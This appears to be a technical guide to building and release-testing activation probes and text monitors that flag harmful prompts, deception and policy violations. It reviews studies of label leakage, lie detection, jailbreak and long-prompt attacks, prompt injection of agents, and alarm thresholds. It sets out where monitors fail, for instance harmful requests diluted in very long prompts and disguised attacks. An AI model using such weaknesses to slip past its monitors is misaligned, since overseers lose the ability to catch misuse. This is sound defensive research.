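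1. GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations that shared a subject and a type of user. In one pair, teachers and students either discovered illegal chemical dumping or lost interest in a school compost project.
2. GPT-4o wrote a message for each situation, keeping the two messages as similar as possible. The prompts varied the tone, length, language and form.
3. GPT-4o rated each message from 1 to 10 for its stakes, and rated its own confidence. The team dropped messages with stakes of 4 to 7 or confidence below 8.
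4. The team trained a bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and ignores their order. They used it to find words that gave the answer away, such as "minor" and "trivial", and removed the messages that contained the worst of them.

This produced about 8,000 messages. The bag-of-words classifier was 88.9 per cent accurate on the training data, though the team doesn't say whether this was measured before or after the removal.

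Some false cues remained. The finished probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it when the team deleted the word "emergency". Removing more messages would make the serious examples unnatural, because people in real emergencies use the word. Adding harmless messages that contain "emergency" would weaken the word's link to serious examples while keeping those examples natural, although the team didn't test this.

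The probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on new synthetic messages and averaged about 0.92 on six outside datasets, which included medical reports, tool use and social media posts. A classifier based on word frequencies did much worse on the outside data, so the probe had learned more than vocabulary. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the best probe caught 43 per cent of high-stakes cases and the best text monitor 55 per cent.

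In an online summary, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that 32 labelled examples from the target data raised a probe's mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that 256 raised it above 0.97. These examples came from the same datasets as the test messages, so a team whose traffic keeps changing would probably gain less. The synthetic data still improved the probe even when all 256 of these examples were available, so a team can start with synthetic messages and add real ones as analysts label them.

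### Checking the labels

GPT-4o also labelled the outside datasets, so a probe could score well by learning which messages GPT-4o labels high-stakes. To check the labels, McKenzie and colleagues annotated 20 messages from each dataset by hand, with two annotators per message. The annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 86.7 per cent of high-or-low judgements and with each other on 77.6 per cent.

These figures don't show that GPT-4o judges better than people. The margins of error were about 9 and 14 percentage points, so the two ranges overlap. The annotators were the paper's main contributors, and the datasets already excluded cases that GPT-4o found ambiguous. Agreement was lowest on a multilingual dataset that often required cultural knowledge, at 75 per cent with GPT-4o and 58 per cent between annotators.

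Human agreement can also be lower because both people make errors. If GPT-4o made no errors and each person independently misjudged 13.3 per cent of messages, each would agree with GPT-4o 86.7 per cent of the time. The two people would agree with each other when both were right or both were wrong, which is 0.867² + 0.133², or about 77 per cent of the time. The observed figures fit this explanation, but they also fit others, such as GPT-4o sharing errors with the annotators.

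When the facts are verifiable, planting known errors is a more informative check than an agreement rate alone, because it measures missed errors and false alarms separately. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used a Claude model with web search to label invented names, dates and citations. A human annotator matched its labels in 84 per cent of 50 cases. The team then inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling system found 80.6 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 15.8 per cent of the unchanged items.

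### Public benchmarks and label leakage

Public collections of harmful prompts often contain no harmless ones, so researchers take those from another dataset. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes trained on such combinations. One probe on Llama-3.1-8B was 99.5 per cent accurate on held-out prompts from its own two datasets but recognised only 29 per cent of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a third dataset. Within the original datasets, simple classifiers based on short word sequences were usually more than 95 per cent accurate.

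To find out what the probes had learned, the team used GPT-4o to make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread" in a request for instructions. Another Llama probe classified only 20.6 per cent of these rewrites correctly. After GPT-4o paraphrased them, the figure rose to 96 per cent, so the probe had relied heavily on the phrasing. The probes also reacted to trigger words, flagging 40 to 80 per cent of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process. The training sets did not deliberately include harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones, so these results are stronger evidence against the choice of data than against probes in general.

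Label leakage occurs when a text contains clues to its label that would be missing in real use. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in benchmarks for detecting breaches of written rules. In one benchmark, OmniCompliance, each case had a rule, a scenario and a field stating the outcome, such as a fine for privacy violations, so a detector could read the answer directly from that field.

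Deleting the field barely helped. The team's concept vector for compliance, which reads the model's activations, scored an AUROC of 0.968 with the field and 0.952 when refitted without it. A word-count classifier still scored 0.896 on the shortened cases. Even a direction in activation space learned from film-review sentiment scored 0.914, probably because the scenarios describe violations in negative language.

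Sadhu and colleagues applied the same check to six more benchmarks. They called a benchmark degenerate if simple word counts could largely solve it.

| Benchmark | Word counts, AUROC | Activation readout, AUROC | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | 0.982 | 0.784 | Degenerate |
| AIReg-Bench | 0.957 | 0.943 | Degenerate |
| SafePyramid | Above 0.90 | 0.871 | Degenerate |
| OmniCompliance | 0.896 | 0.952 | Degenerate |
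| CompliBench | 0.879 | 0.700 | Borderline |
| FlexBench | 0.802 | 0.832 | Clean |
| IFEval | 0.574 | 0.628 | Clean |

The boundary between the verdicts is a matter of judgement. OmniCompliance is the least clear of the four degenerate cases, because the readout beat word counts there. The readout's lead shrinks to 0.027 against the best of several simple baselines in each regulatory area. AIReg-Bench leaks even though human experts labelled it, so careful labelling doesn't prevent leakage. On the two clean benchmarks, the readout only slightly outperformed word counts.

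Sadhu and colleagues trace the leakage to the order of work. A writer who knows the verdict before describing the case will tend to hint at it in the description. Synthetic training data carry the same risk, because a model asked for a high-stakes message is given the label before it generates the text. The model that wrote GAVEL's training texts was also given the label first.

A word-count baseline is an easy check for any of these sources. The team trains a word-count classifier on the same examples as the probe and tests both on the same held-out set. If their scores are close, the test doesn't establish whether the probe relies on vocabulary or has learned something more, so the next step is to test both on data from another source, as McKenzie and colleagues did.

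### Text the monitored model did not write

Researchers call text on-policy if the monitored model generated it and off-policy if a person or another model did. The monitored model produces activations when it processes an off-policy reply, but they may differ from those it produces when generating its own reply.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) compared off-policy and on-policy text for lie detection in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. The off-policy text consisted of truthful and deceptive replies written in advance by people or leading commercial models. For the on-policy text, they prompted the monitored model to produce both kinds of reply and had a language model verify them. About 90 per cent of the prompts yielded a usable pair.

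Probes trained on off-policy replies did badly on the model's own replies. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with thresholds set to catch nearly all lies, they flagged more than half of the truthful replies. On the 70-billion-parameter version, probes trained and tested on the model's own text kept false positives low up to a true-positive rate of 90 per cent. Probes trained on the larger model's own text also did badly on off-policy replies, so whether the training text matches the test text seems to matter more than who wrote the training text.

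Obeso and colleagues found almost no such penalty for hallucinations. Their probe for Mistral-Small-24B performed about as well when they trained it on text from Llama-3.1-8B as on Mistral's own, with AUROC differing by at most 0.02. Both models had answered the same kinds of prompts at length, whereas the off-policy replies in the lie-detection study were shorter than the monitored model's. Whether a statement is a lie also depends on what the writer believes, whereas an invented citation is false no matter who writes it. Either difference could explain the contrasting results, and no experiment has separated their effects.

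On-policy text, meaning text the monitored model generated, seems to help modestly. The evidence comes from a related tool, the activation oracle, which is a language model trained to interpret another model's activations. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), replacing web text with the monitored model's own reasoning in part of the training data raised a benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.274.

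A rule that reads only users' messages largely avoids the problem with borrowed text, because the monitored model doesn't write those messages in use either. For a rule that reads the model's replies, a team can start with borrowed text, but it should measure false positives on harmless replies from its own model before choosing a threshold, because the lie detectors failed on such replies.

### The provenance record

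A provenance record shows where each example came from and what people or software did to it. The entries below describe a solicitor's final notice about an unpaid bill, which is an invented hard negative for a threat rule.

| Field | Example entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Model-written hard negative | Published practice |
| Generator and prompt | Model name and exact version; full prompt; sampling settings | Model and prompt published; the rest inferred |
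| Labeller | Harmless; labelling model, prompt and cut-offs; confirmed by one analyst | Published for whole datasets; inferred for single examples |
| Licence and privacy basis | Generator's terms allow this use; no personal data | Licences and scrubbing published; recording a privacy basis inferred |
| Date | Written 3 March 2026, labelled 5 March | Inferred |
| Near-duplicate check | Method, date and closest match | Published practice |
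| Split | Training, in the same group as its paired threat | Published practice |
| Content hash | SHA-256 value of the exact text | Inferred |

Published practice comes mainly from research papers, which document whole datasets. McKenzie and colleagues print the prompts they used to generate and label data, and list the licence of each outside dataset. Recording these details for every example is our own suggestion, inferred from what a team needs when it has to find and remove a bad batch.

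The team's own documentation shows why cut-offs belong in the record. The paper gives two confidence cut-offs for keeping an outside example, 6 in one appendix and 8 in another. The online summary also describes the word filter differently from the paper, as removing the bag-of-words classifier's most confident predictions. Anyone rebuilding the dataset from these descriptions would have to guess which version the team used.

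Near-duplicates of training examples can make a test far too easy. For *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google's team made long attack prompts by placing short harmful requests inside large amounts of code. They compared fingerprints of the requests with the training data. Of 2,147 long prompts, 1,711 contained a request already in the training set, so the team excluded those prompts from the test.

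A content hash is a short value computed from a text, and in practice any change to the text produces a different value. The team can use it to confirm that an example is the one they reviewed and to find exact copies. It would have missed Google's duplicates because the surrounding code differed, so the near-duplicate check needs its own field. The hash should cover everything the model received, including any system prompt, because all of it affects the activations. In the closest published precedent, Sadhu and colleagues label each result file, rather than each example, with the model, random seed and code version.

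They also put examples that share text in the same split. By the same logic, the two messages in each of McKenzie's pairs belong in the same split, since they share a subject and a style. Recording each example's date makes it easier to find examples that predate a change in the product or the labelling policy, and to delete user data on time.

### Why to keep the text

Activations belong to one version of one model, so the team needs the original texts to retrain a probe after a model update. It also needs them to run a word-count baseline or have someone check a doubtful label.

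Text also takes up much less space than activations. At two bytes per number, Llama-3.1-8B's activations for a 100-token message take up about 26 megabytes, while the message itself is usually under a kilobyte. Saving activations from the layer in use can still speed up training, if the team can recreate them.

For on-policy examples, the team should keep the prompts as well as the replies. When the model changes, the new version may write differently. The team can then use the saved prompts to generate and label new replies, and check whether the old ones still represent what the rule will read.

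User traffic is harder to keep because a privacy policy may require the team to delete it after a fixed period. A rule trained only on that traffic could not be rebuilt afterward. Before the deletion, the team can write replacement examples and check that a probe trained on them performs about as well as one trained on the originals.

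## Testing a rule before release

A test on held-out examples from the same sources as the training data can miss two faults. The rule may fail on inputs that look different, such as much longer prompts, or it may detect something other than what it is named for. A rule can have either fault without the other, so each needs its own test.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests probes that read users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect cyber misuse. The tests use nine sets of prompts, which include jailbreaks (prompts altered to get past a model's safeguards) and other attacks.

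| Test set | Contents | Kind used in training | Kind used in validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | Everyday coding prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Short hard negatives | Harmless security questions | Yes | No |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | Conversations about security that stay harmless | Yes | No |
| Ordinary long requests | Coding prompts with whole code repositories attached | No | No |
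| Short attacks | Direct requests for help with an attack | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Conversations that gradually become malicious | Yes | No |
| Long attacks | Harmful requests placed among code repositories | No | No |
| Published jailbreaks | Short attacks altered by publicly known means | No | No |
| Automated red teaming | Short attacks that a language model disguised | No | No |

No individual prompt appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The team reserved four kinds of prompt for the final test. Three more kinds appeared in training but not in validation, where the team set the thresholds. The ordinary short requests were all about coding in the test set, while the validation set had no coding requests among them.

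Disguising an attack can accidentally make it harmless, in which case a probe should not flag it. The team therefore used a language model to check that Gemini's answer to each disguised prompt was still harmful. Any test set built by rewriting prompts needs a similar check that its labels are still correct.

### How a probe combines its token scores

A probe scores every token and then has to combine the scores into one for the whole prompt. The simplest design takes the average. For a prompt of n tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ:

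mean probe = (1/n) × Σ w · xⱼ

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. In Google's version, a small neural network first transforms each activation xⱼ into a shorter vector yⱼ. The probe then uses one learned vector, q, to set each token's weight and another, v, to set its score:

attention probe = Σ aⱼ (v · yⱼ) / Σ aⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q · yⱼ)

The probe does this with several pairs of q and v, called heads, and adds the results. The design that the team selected, the maximum of rolling means, computes the same weighted average within each run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

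rolling probe = maximum over t of [Σ aⱼ (v · yⱼ) / Σ aⱼ], summing over the ten tokens that end at t

Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that each score 5, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. The attention probe gives each harmful token 100 times the weight of any other token, and the rule fires when the probe's overall score is above zero.

| Length of prompt | Mean | Attention | Maximum of rolling means |
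|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens | 3.00 | 4.97 | 5.00 |
| 1,000 tokens | −0.88 | 3.03 | 5.00 |
| 900,000 tokens | −1.00 | −0.99 | 5.00 |

The mean probe misses the request in a prompt of 1,000 tokens. The attention probe still detects it at that length, but 900,000 ordinary tokens would outweigh the request even if the probe gave each of the request's tokens a hundred times more weight. Google's long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the team built the long attacks in a similar way.

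Taking a maximum raises the risk of false alarms on long prompts. A harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens contains almost 900,000 runs of ten tokens. If one run in a million crossed the threshold, and the errors were independent, about 59 per cent of such prompts would raise a false alarm. A long-prompt test therefore needs harmless prompts as well as attacks.

### What the nine sets revealed

The table gives each method's error rate as a percentage. The last row is the team's weighted average, which gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash is used here as a text monitor.

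| Test set | Mean probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts flagged* | | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 1.05 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Short hard negatives | 11.41 | 10.07 | 6.71 | 14.09 |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | 8.20 | 3.28 | 11.48 | 19.67 |
| Ordinary long requests | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.23 | 0.7 |
| *Attacks missed* | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.69 | 9.98 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
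| Multi-turn attacks | 63.32 | 35.91 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
| Long attacks | 99.13 | 87.88 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Published jailbreaks | 70.48 | 2.40 | 2.41 | 8.74 |
| Automated red teaming | 47.56 | 43.39 | 42.46 | 20.65 |
| **Weighted error** | 6.18 | 3.53 | 2.64 | 2.04 |

The attention probe and the selected probe perform almost equally on short attacks, but on long ones the attention probe missed 87.88 per cent and the selected probe missed 3.03 per cent. A test on data from the same source as the training examples could have favoured the wrong design. On public datasets of that kind, the attention probe had the highest median AUROC of the team's designs, at 0.983, and the rolling design scored 0.979.

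The attention probe's weighted error, 3.53 per cent, is only slightly higher than the selected probe's, although the attention probe would let through nearly nine in ten long attacks. A team should therefore set a separate error limit for each test set.

Another design, which took the highest-scoring single token for each head, caught every long attack but flagged 82 per cent of the long harmless prompts. Averaging over ten tokens seems to suppress isolated high scores. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, missing 1.34 per cent of long attacks, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

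In the results table, a variant of the selected probe scored 2.50 per cent, behind both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 2.21 per cent. Google's team nevertheless writes that this variant outperformed all the language models. The margins of error are wide enough that the order of the leading methods is uncertain. The probe's clear advantage is its cost, which the team puts at less than a ten-thousandth of a language model's.

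Some of the test sets were probably small. Nearly all the published rates for long attacks are multiples of 1/231, and those for multi-turn hard negatives are multiples of 1/61. If those are the sizes of the sets, the selected probe missed 7 of 231 long attacks and flagged 7 of 61 harmless conversations. Its true miss rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 6 per cent, and its true false-positive rate anywhere from 6 to 22 per cent. The gap between 3 and 88 per cent is far too large to be due to chance, but 61 conversations are too few to tell a false-positive rate of 8 per cent from one of 15.

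### Training the same probe 100 times

Training a probe starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can give different detectors. A number called a seed fixes the random choices. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the probe with the lowest validation error. The table compares that probe's weighted test error with the median and lowest test errors across the 100 seeds.

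| Design | Median seed | Seed chosen on validation data | Best seed on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of rolling means (selected) | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Attention | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Rolling design with 20 heads, scored by single-token maximum | 7.6% | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| Mean | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Mean probe's weights with an exponential moving average | 8.4% | 8.6% | 4.7% |

Choosing a seed usually helped a little, but in the last row the chosen seed did worse than the median. The validation data contained no long prompts, so it could not be used to identify which seeds handled them well. A team also can't expect to match the best seed on the test data, because picking that seed requires the test answers.

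The selected design's error varied less across seeds than that of most designs, which makes it easier to maintain. Every retraining uses a new seed, so a design whose typical error is well above its best run's may get worse by chance. The team compared its leading designs by resampling their seeds and found no significant difference between them.

### Pairs that differ only in the request

Trigger words can mislead a probe, so a release test should include cases that differ only in the feature that should decide the verdict. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) uses pairs of requests, one harmful and one legitimate, with the same topic and similar wording. For example, one person might want to analyse a malicious program during an authorised investigation, and another might want to adapt it for an attack.

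Schwarz trained difference-of-means probes on five open models, using 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones from two public datasets. He set each threshold to catch about 95 per cent of a separate harmful sample, then applied the probes unchanged to 70 pairs.

| Measure, range over five models | Broad test data | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Harmful requests detected | 94–98% | 94–100% |
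| Harmless requests flagged | 0–1.2% | 69–99% |

The harmless requests in the broad test came from XSTest, a well-known benchmark that checks for excessive blocking using safe prompts that sound dangerous. A team that relied on it would have approved all five probes, but the worst two flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests in the pairs.

The probes still scored the harmful request higher than its partner in 83 to 93 per cent of pairs. But a rule needs a single threshold that works across all topics. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests in one pair score 9 and 8, and those in another score 5 and 4. Both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request that scored 5 also flags the harmless one that scored 8.

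Other kinds of classifier trained on the same broad data made the opposite error. They flagged at most 21 per cent of the harmless partners but caught only 20 to 67 per cent of the harmful requests. Training on matched pairs worked much better, raising the AUROC on held-out pairs to between 0.980 and 0.995 on the three models tested, so the activations did contain the information needed to tell harmful requests from their harmless partners. Text-only classifiers trained on the same pairs did about as well. The pairs are therefore a useful test of a probe, although a good result on them is weak evidence that the probe needs activations.

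Language models wrote the pairs and Schwarz reviewed them by hand, so part of the drop could come from the language models' writing style. Two of the five models tested were also versions whose publishers had altered their refusal behaviour. But the AUROC fell on all five models, and fell again on three other collections of pairs.

### Swapping the governing rule

If a detector is supposed to apply a written policy, a tester can test it by changing the policy. Sadhu and colleagues give the example of a company that has kept personal data for 400 days under a rule requiring deletion within 90. A detector correctly flags the case, but still flags it after the tester removes the rule or replaces it with an unrelated one. They call this failure rule blindness, meaning that the verdict depends on the scenario and little or not at all on the rule.

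They first retrained their concept vector for compliance with the rule altered in different ways, across 20 areas of regulation.

| Text given to the model | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Scenario with the correct rule | 0.952 |
| Scenario with no rule | 0.955 |
| Scenario with another rule from the same area | 0.955 |
| Scenario with a rule from a different area | 0.955 |
| Rule with no scenario | 0.563 |

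No area showed a significant drop when the rule was missing or wrong. This result alone doesn't show whether the probe could use a rule, because the cases come from OmniCompliance, whose scenarios leak their labels.

Sadhu and colleagues therefore wrote a benchmark that can't be solved without reading the rule. Each set pairs each of two rules with each of two scenarios. In one set, a bank applies simplified customer checks to a dormant account holding $2,500, and each rule allows such checks only below a certain balance.

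| | Retail account, $2,500 | Institutional account, $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule A:** limits of $1,000 for retail and $5,000 for institutional accounts | Violation | Compliant |
| **Rule B:** limits of $5,000 for retail and $1,000 for institutional accounts | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule and each scenario appears once with each verdict, so neither alone predicts the answer. A detector has to find the type of account, look up its limit and compare the two amounts. A detector that ignores the rule gives the same verdict on a scenario under both rules, so it is right in exactly two of the four cases. Across 200 such sets of four, a word-count classifier had an AUROC of exactly 0.500.

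| Detector | AUROC | Sets with all four verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.500 | 6.25% |
| Existing concept vector, on three models | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Best probe retrained on the crossed cases | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard, given the rule | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answering in one token | 0.507 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

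Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, two text monitors with fixed categories of harm, never receive the rule, so they couldn't have passed. Latent Policy Guard's results are more informative because its designers built it to apply whatever policy it is given. In a separate test, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the rule behind each violation it had flagged with one that permitted the conduct, and only 7.1 per cent of the verdicts changed. Yet in related conditions the guard correctly cited the governing rule's position 91 to 95 per cent of the time, so an analyst shouldn't take a correct citation in an alert as evidence that the detector applied the rule.

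Step-by-step reasoning avoided the failure, but Sadhu and colleagues tested it on only 40 of the 200 sets, with one prompt. It also used much more computation than a one-token answer. The result still shows that the benchmark is solvable. The retrained probes also did better on larger models, rising from chance on a model with 1 billion parameters to 0.616 and 0.670 on two with 8 billion. Probes on much larger models might do better still, but this experiment didn't include any.

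A rule-blind detector can still be useful if its name describes what it measures. The compliance vector ranks cases by how much they resemble violations, which may be enough to choose which ones a person or a reasoning model should read. Calling it "data kept beyond the legal limit" would lead analysts to believe that it compares how long data was kept with the legal limit, which it doesn't.

### Random directions as a control

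An AUROC of 0.5, the usual baseline for a useless detector, can be too low. Sadhu and colleagues replaced their learned concept vector with 200 random directions and put each through the same procedure, which included choosing the best of 17 layers on validation data. The random directions had an average AUROC of 0.714 on the test data.

The choice of layer explains this. In any one layer, a random direction overlaps slightly with the real difference between the two groups, and is equally likely to point the right way or the wrong way. Choosing the layer with the highest validation score favours an overlap that points the right way. The advantage carries over to the test data because the validation and test data come from the same benchmark. The compliance vector's 0.952 should therefore be compared with about 0.71, which makes the gain much smaller than it first appears.

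A team has to measure this reference point for its own search, because it varies with the search and the task. A wider search raised the average score of random directions to 0.775, while the averages on tasks about truth and sentiment ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. More data did not remove the effect, as random directions still scored 0.586 on the sentiment task with 2,000 pairs of examples.

Sadhu and colleagues also set a pass criterion before running any experiments. Their vector had to beat the strongest simple baseline significantly in at least 12 of the 20 areas, and it did so in 11. An earlier calculation had given 13 because a filter silently dropped one of the baselines and a rounding error turned a failure into a pass. Errors like these are why the code that decides whether a rule passes needs its own tests. Without a fixed criterion, nobody would have had much reason to look for either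 mistake.

### Testing the alarm at its final threshold

A release test should measure the alarms analysts will receive at the threshold in use. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows how far performance at a threshold can differ from the AUROC. On McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes data, a detector combining activations with word features had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64 per cent of cases at a threshold set to limit false alarms to 5 per cent. In a test of AI agents that had read malicious instructions planted in a tool's output, one probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 harmful cases at a threshold set for the same 5 per cent limit. Another probe in that test gave nearly 19 per cent false alarms at a threshold meant to allow at most 10 per cent.

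False alarms also accumulate over the steps of an agent's task, as they do over a long conversation. If the errors are independent, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate per step gives about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in ten steps, so a team whose analysts review whole tasks should count false alarms per task.

Gao also derives the minimum number of harmless cases a team needs to certify a threshold. Suppose the team sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. If more than 5 per cent of all harmless cases score above that threshold, then all m cases fell outside the top 5 per cent, which has a probability of at most 0.95ᵐ. To keep that probability at or below 5 per cent, m must be at least 59. If the team allows up to 10 per cent of harmless cases to score above the threshold, it needs 29. By the same formula, a 1 per cent limit needs 299 cases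 and a 0.1 per cent limit needs 2,995.

The harmless cases used to set a threshold must be independent, so many steps from one task count only once. Gao's test of web agents scored 2,237 steps, but only 23 independent harmless task templates were available for setting the threshold, so his procedure did not set one. Without a threshold there were no alarms, which a less careful procedure could have reported as a false-positive rate of zero.

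### A release test suite

The suite below combines these tests. No published study has tested the full suite. The pass criteria are examples that a team should adapt to the harm at stake and the number of alerts it can review.

| Test | Procedure | Example of a pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Rule logic | Run one example for each element and each branch of the predicate | Every branch behaves as written |
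| Unfamiliar inputs | Build a separate set for each expected difference in length, number of turns or product, and keep some kinds out of training and validation | No set's miss rate is more than 10 percentage points above that for short, familiar attacks |
| Ordinary traffic | Draw random harmless conversations and count alarms per conversation | No alarms in 299 conversations, for a 1 per cent limit |
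| Repeated training | Train with at least ten seeds and choose one on validation data | The median seed also meets the other criteria |
| Matched pairs | Test 70 pairs that share a topic and differ in the request | The rule catches at least 80 per cent of harmful requests and flags at most 8 of the 70 harmless ones |
| Rule swap, if the rule applies a written policy | Cross two policies with two scenarios | All four verdicts are right in at least half of the sets |
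| Random directions | Put 200 random directions through the same search for layers and settings | The probe scores higher than at least 190 of them |
| Word counts | Compare the probe with a word-count baseline on data from another source | The probe's lead is statistically significant |

Some of the figures are based on the studies. Gao set 80 per cent as the lowest acceptable detection rate before analysing his results, and none of his detectors reached it at both of his false-alarm limits. Schwarz treated a false-positive rate reliably above 20 per cent on matched pairs as a sign of failure. At most 8 false positives out of 70 gives about 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 20 per cent. But Schwarz describes his limits as criteria for a study, and a busy service would probably need a stricter limit.

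Before opening the test data, the team should write down the criteria and freeze the probe's weights, layer, window and threshold, then run the final test once. If the rule fails and someone adjusts it in response, the old test data have become development data, and the next attempt needs new examples. Google's team chose its probe after comparing designs on the test sets, so the 2.64 per cent may make the probe look slightly better than it is. The team also searched for new designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. The search used feedback from some long prompts, so the resulting probes' scores on long prompts are not a clean test of unfamiliar inputs.

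A rule that fails a test can sometimes be fixed or released for a narrower use. By the criteria above, Google's selected probe would pass on long attacks but fail on multi-turn ones, because it missed 26 per cent of them, compared with 9 per cent of short attacks. The training data contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, so collecting more would be an obvious first step. Until then, the team could release the rule for single prompts and use a text monitor for conversations. A rule that fails on matched pairs needs matched training examples, and one that fails the rule swap needs a broader name or a second check by a reasoning model.

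The suite includes no pass mark for evasion, because no detector tested in these studies withstands a determined attempt to evade it.

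## Setting thresholds when harmful cases are rare

Test sets often contain about as many harmful cases as harmless ones, but live traffic may contain one harmful conversation in thousands. A false-positive rate that looks small in a test can then produce far more false alerts than true ones. Axelsson made this argument for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The fallacy is to ignore the base rate, which is how common the condition is. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test is right for 99 per cent of both sick and healthy people, only about 1 per cent of those who test positive have the disease, because healthy people vastly outnumber the sick.

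### Why most alerts are false

The share of alerts that are true depends on the base rate p, the true-positive rate T and the false-positive rate F:

share of true alerts = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, and a rule catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
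|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90 | 90% |

Raising the true-positive rate barely increases the share of alerts that are correct. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, even a rule that caught every harmful conversation would be right in only 1 per cent of its alerts. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-positive rate must fall to about the base rate times the true-positive rate, which is 0.009 per cent here.

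Axelsson's own example was a small computer installation that logged a million records and suffered two intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting ten records. Even with perfect detection, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be true. At one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be true. He assumed the numbers of records and intrusions rather than measuring them, and he knew of no experiments on how many false alarms security staff tolerate. Studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested to him that most would lose trust in a system by the time half its alarms were false.

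Published activation rules are far from these rates. GAVEL's false-positive rate of 8.8 per cent on UltraChat would produce about 88,000 false alerts a day in the service above, and at its average true-positive rate of 94 per cent, about one alert in 940 would be true. Its false-positive rate of 0.8 per cent on DialogSum would produce 8,000 false alerts a day, and one alert in 86 would be true. Neither dataset is a sample of a real service's traffic, so these figures indicate only the scale of the problem. In another experiment, Rozenfeld and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 1 per cent on harmless data.

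Text monitors have the same problem. At the error rates in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the selected probe would raise about 7,000 false alerts per million ordinary short requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash would raise about 3,000.

The base rate also depends on where the rule runs. If one conversation in 100 were harmful, the rule with a 1 per cent false-positive rate would produce 9,000 true alerts and 9,900 false ones. Restricting a rule to a product where misuse is more common can therefore help as much as improving the detector.

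### How alerts accumulate over a long conversation

As with GAVEL's long window, a rule that fires when any segment of a conversation crosses the threshold has many chances to be wrong. If each of n segments has a probability p of a false detection, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a rule has a 0.01 per cent chance of firing falsely on each segment, and these errors are independent, a harmless conversation of 2,000 segments has about an 18 per cent chance of raising at least one false alert. Out of a million such conversations, about 180,000 would be falsely flagged.

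Errors within a conversation are rarely independent. For example, a crime novelist's draft may trigger a threat detector on every page. Gao shows that, whatever the dependence, a conversation of n segments with an error rate of p per segment has an error rate between p and np, which here means between 0.01 and 20 per cent. The rate is lowest when the errors all fall in the same few conversations and highest when no conversation contains more than one. A team therefore can't predict the number of alerts from the rate per segment alone.

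False-positive rates in Google's tests also vary widely with prompt length. One single-token probe flagged 82 per cent of the long harmless prompts, which the team built by adding code repositories to ordinary requests, but only 1.1 per cent of the short ones. A similar probe flagged 7.8 per cent of the long prompts and 0.3 per cent of the short ones.

The practical way to set the threshold is to record the highest score in each whole harmless conversation and choose a threshold from those maxima, as Gao does for agents' tasks. The harmless conversations need to be as long as those in live traffic, or the threshold will be too low.

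Setting a threshold this way can make a monitor miss many more harmful cases. In his test of agents that had read planted instructions, Gao counted from one to ten attempts at each task and reset the threshold for each number of attempts to keep false alarms within 5 per cent of tasks. A text-based monitor detected 36 per cent of harmful cases with one attempt per task and 5 per cent with ten. There were only 14 harmful cases with one attempt and 38 with ten, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

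### Combining conditions

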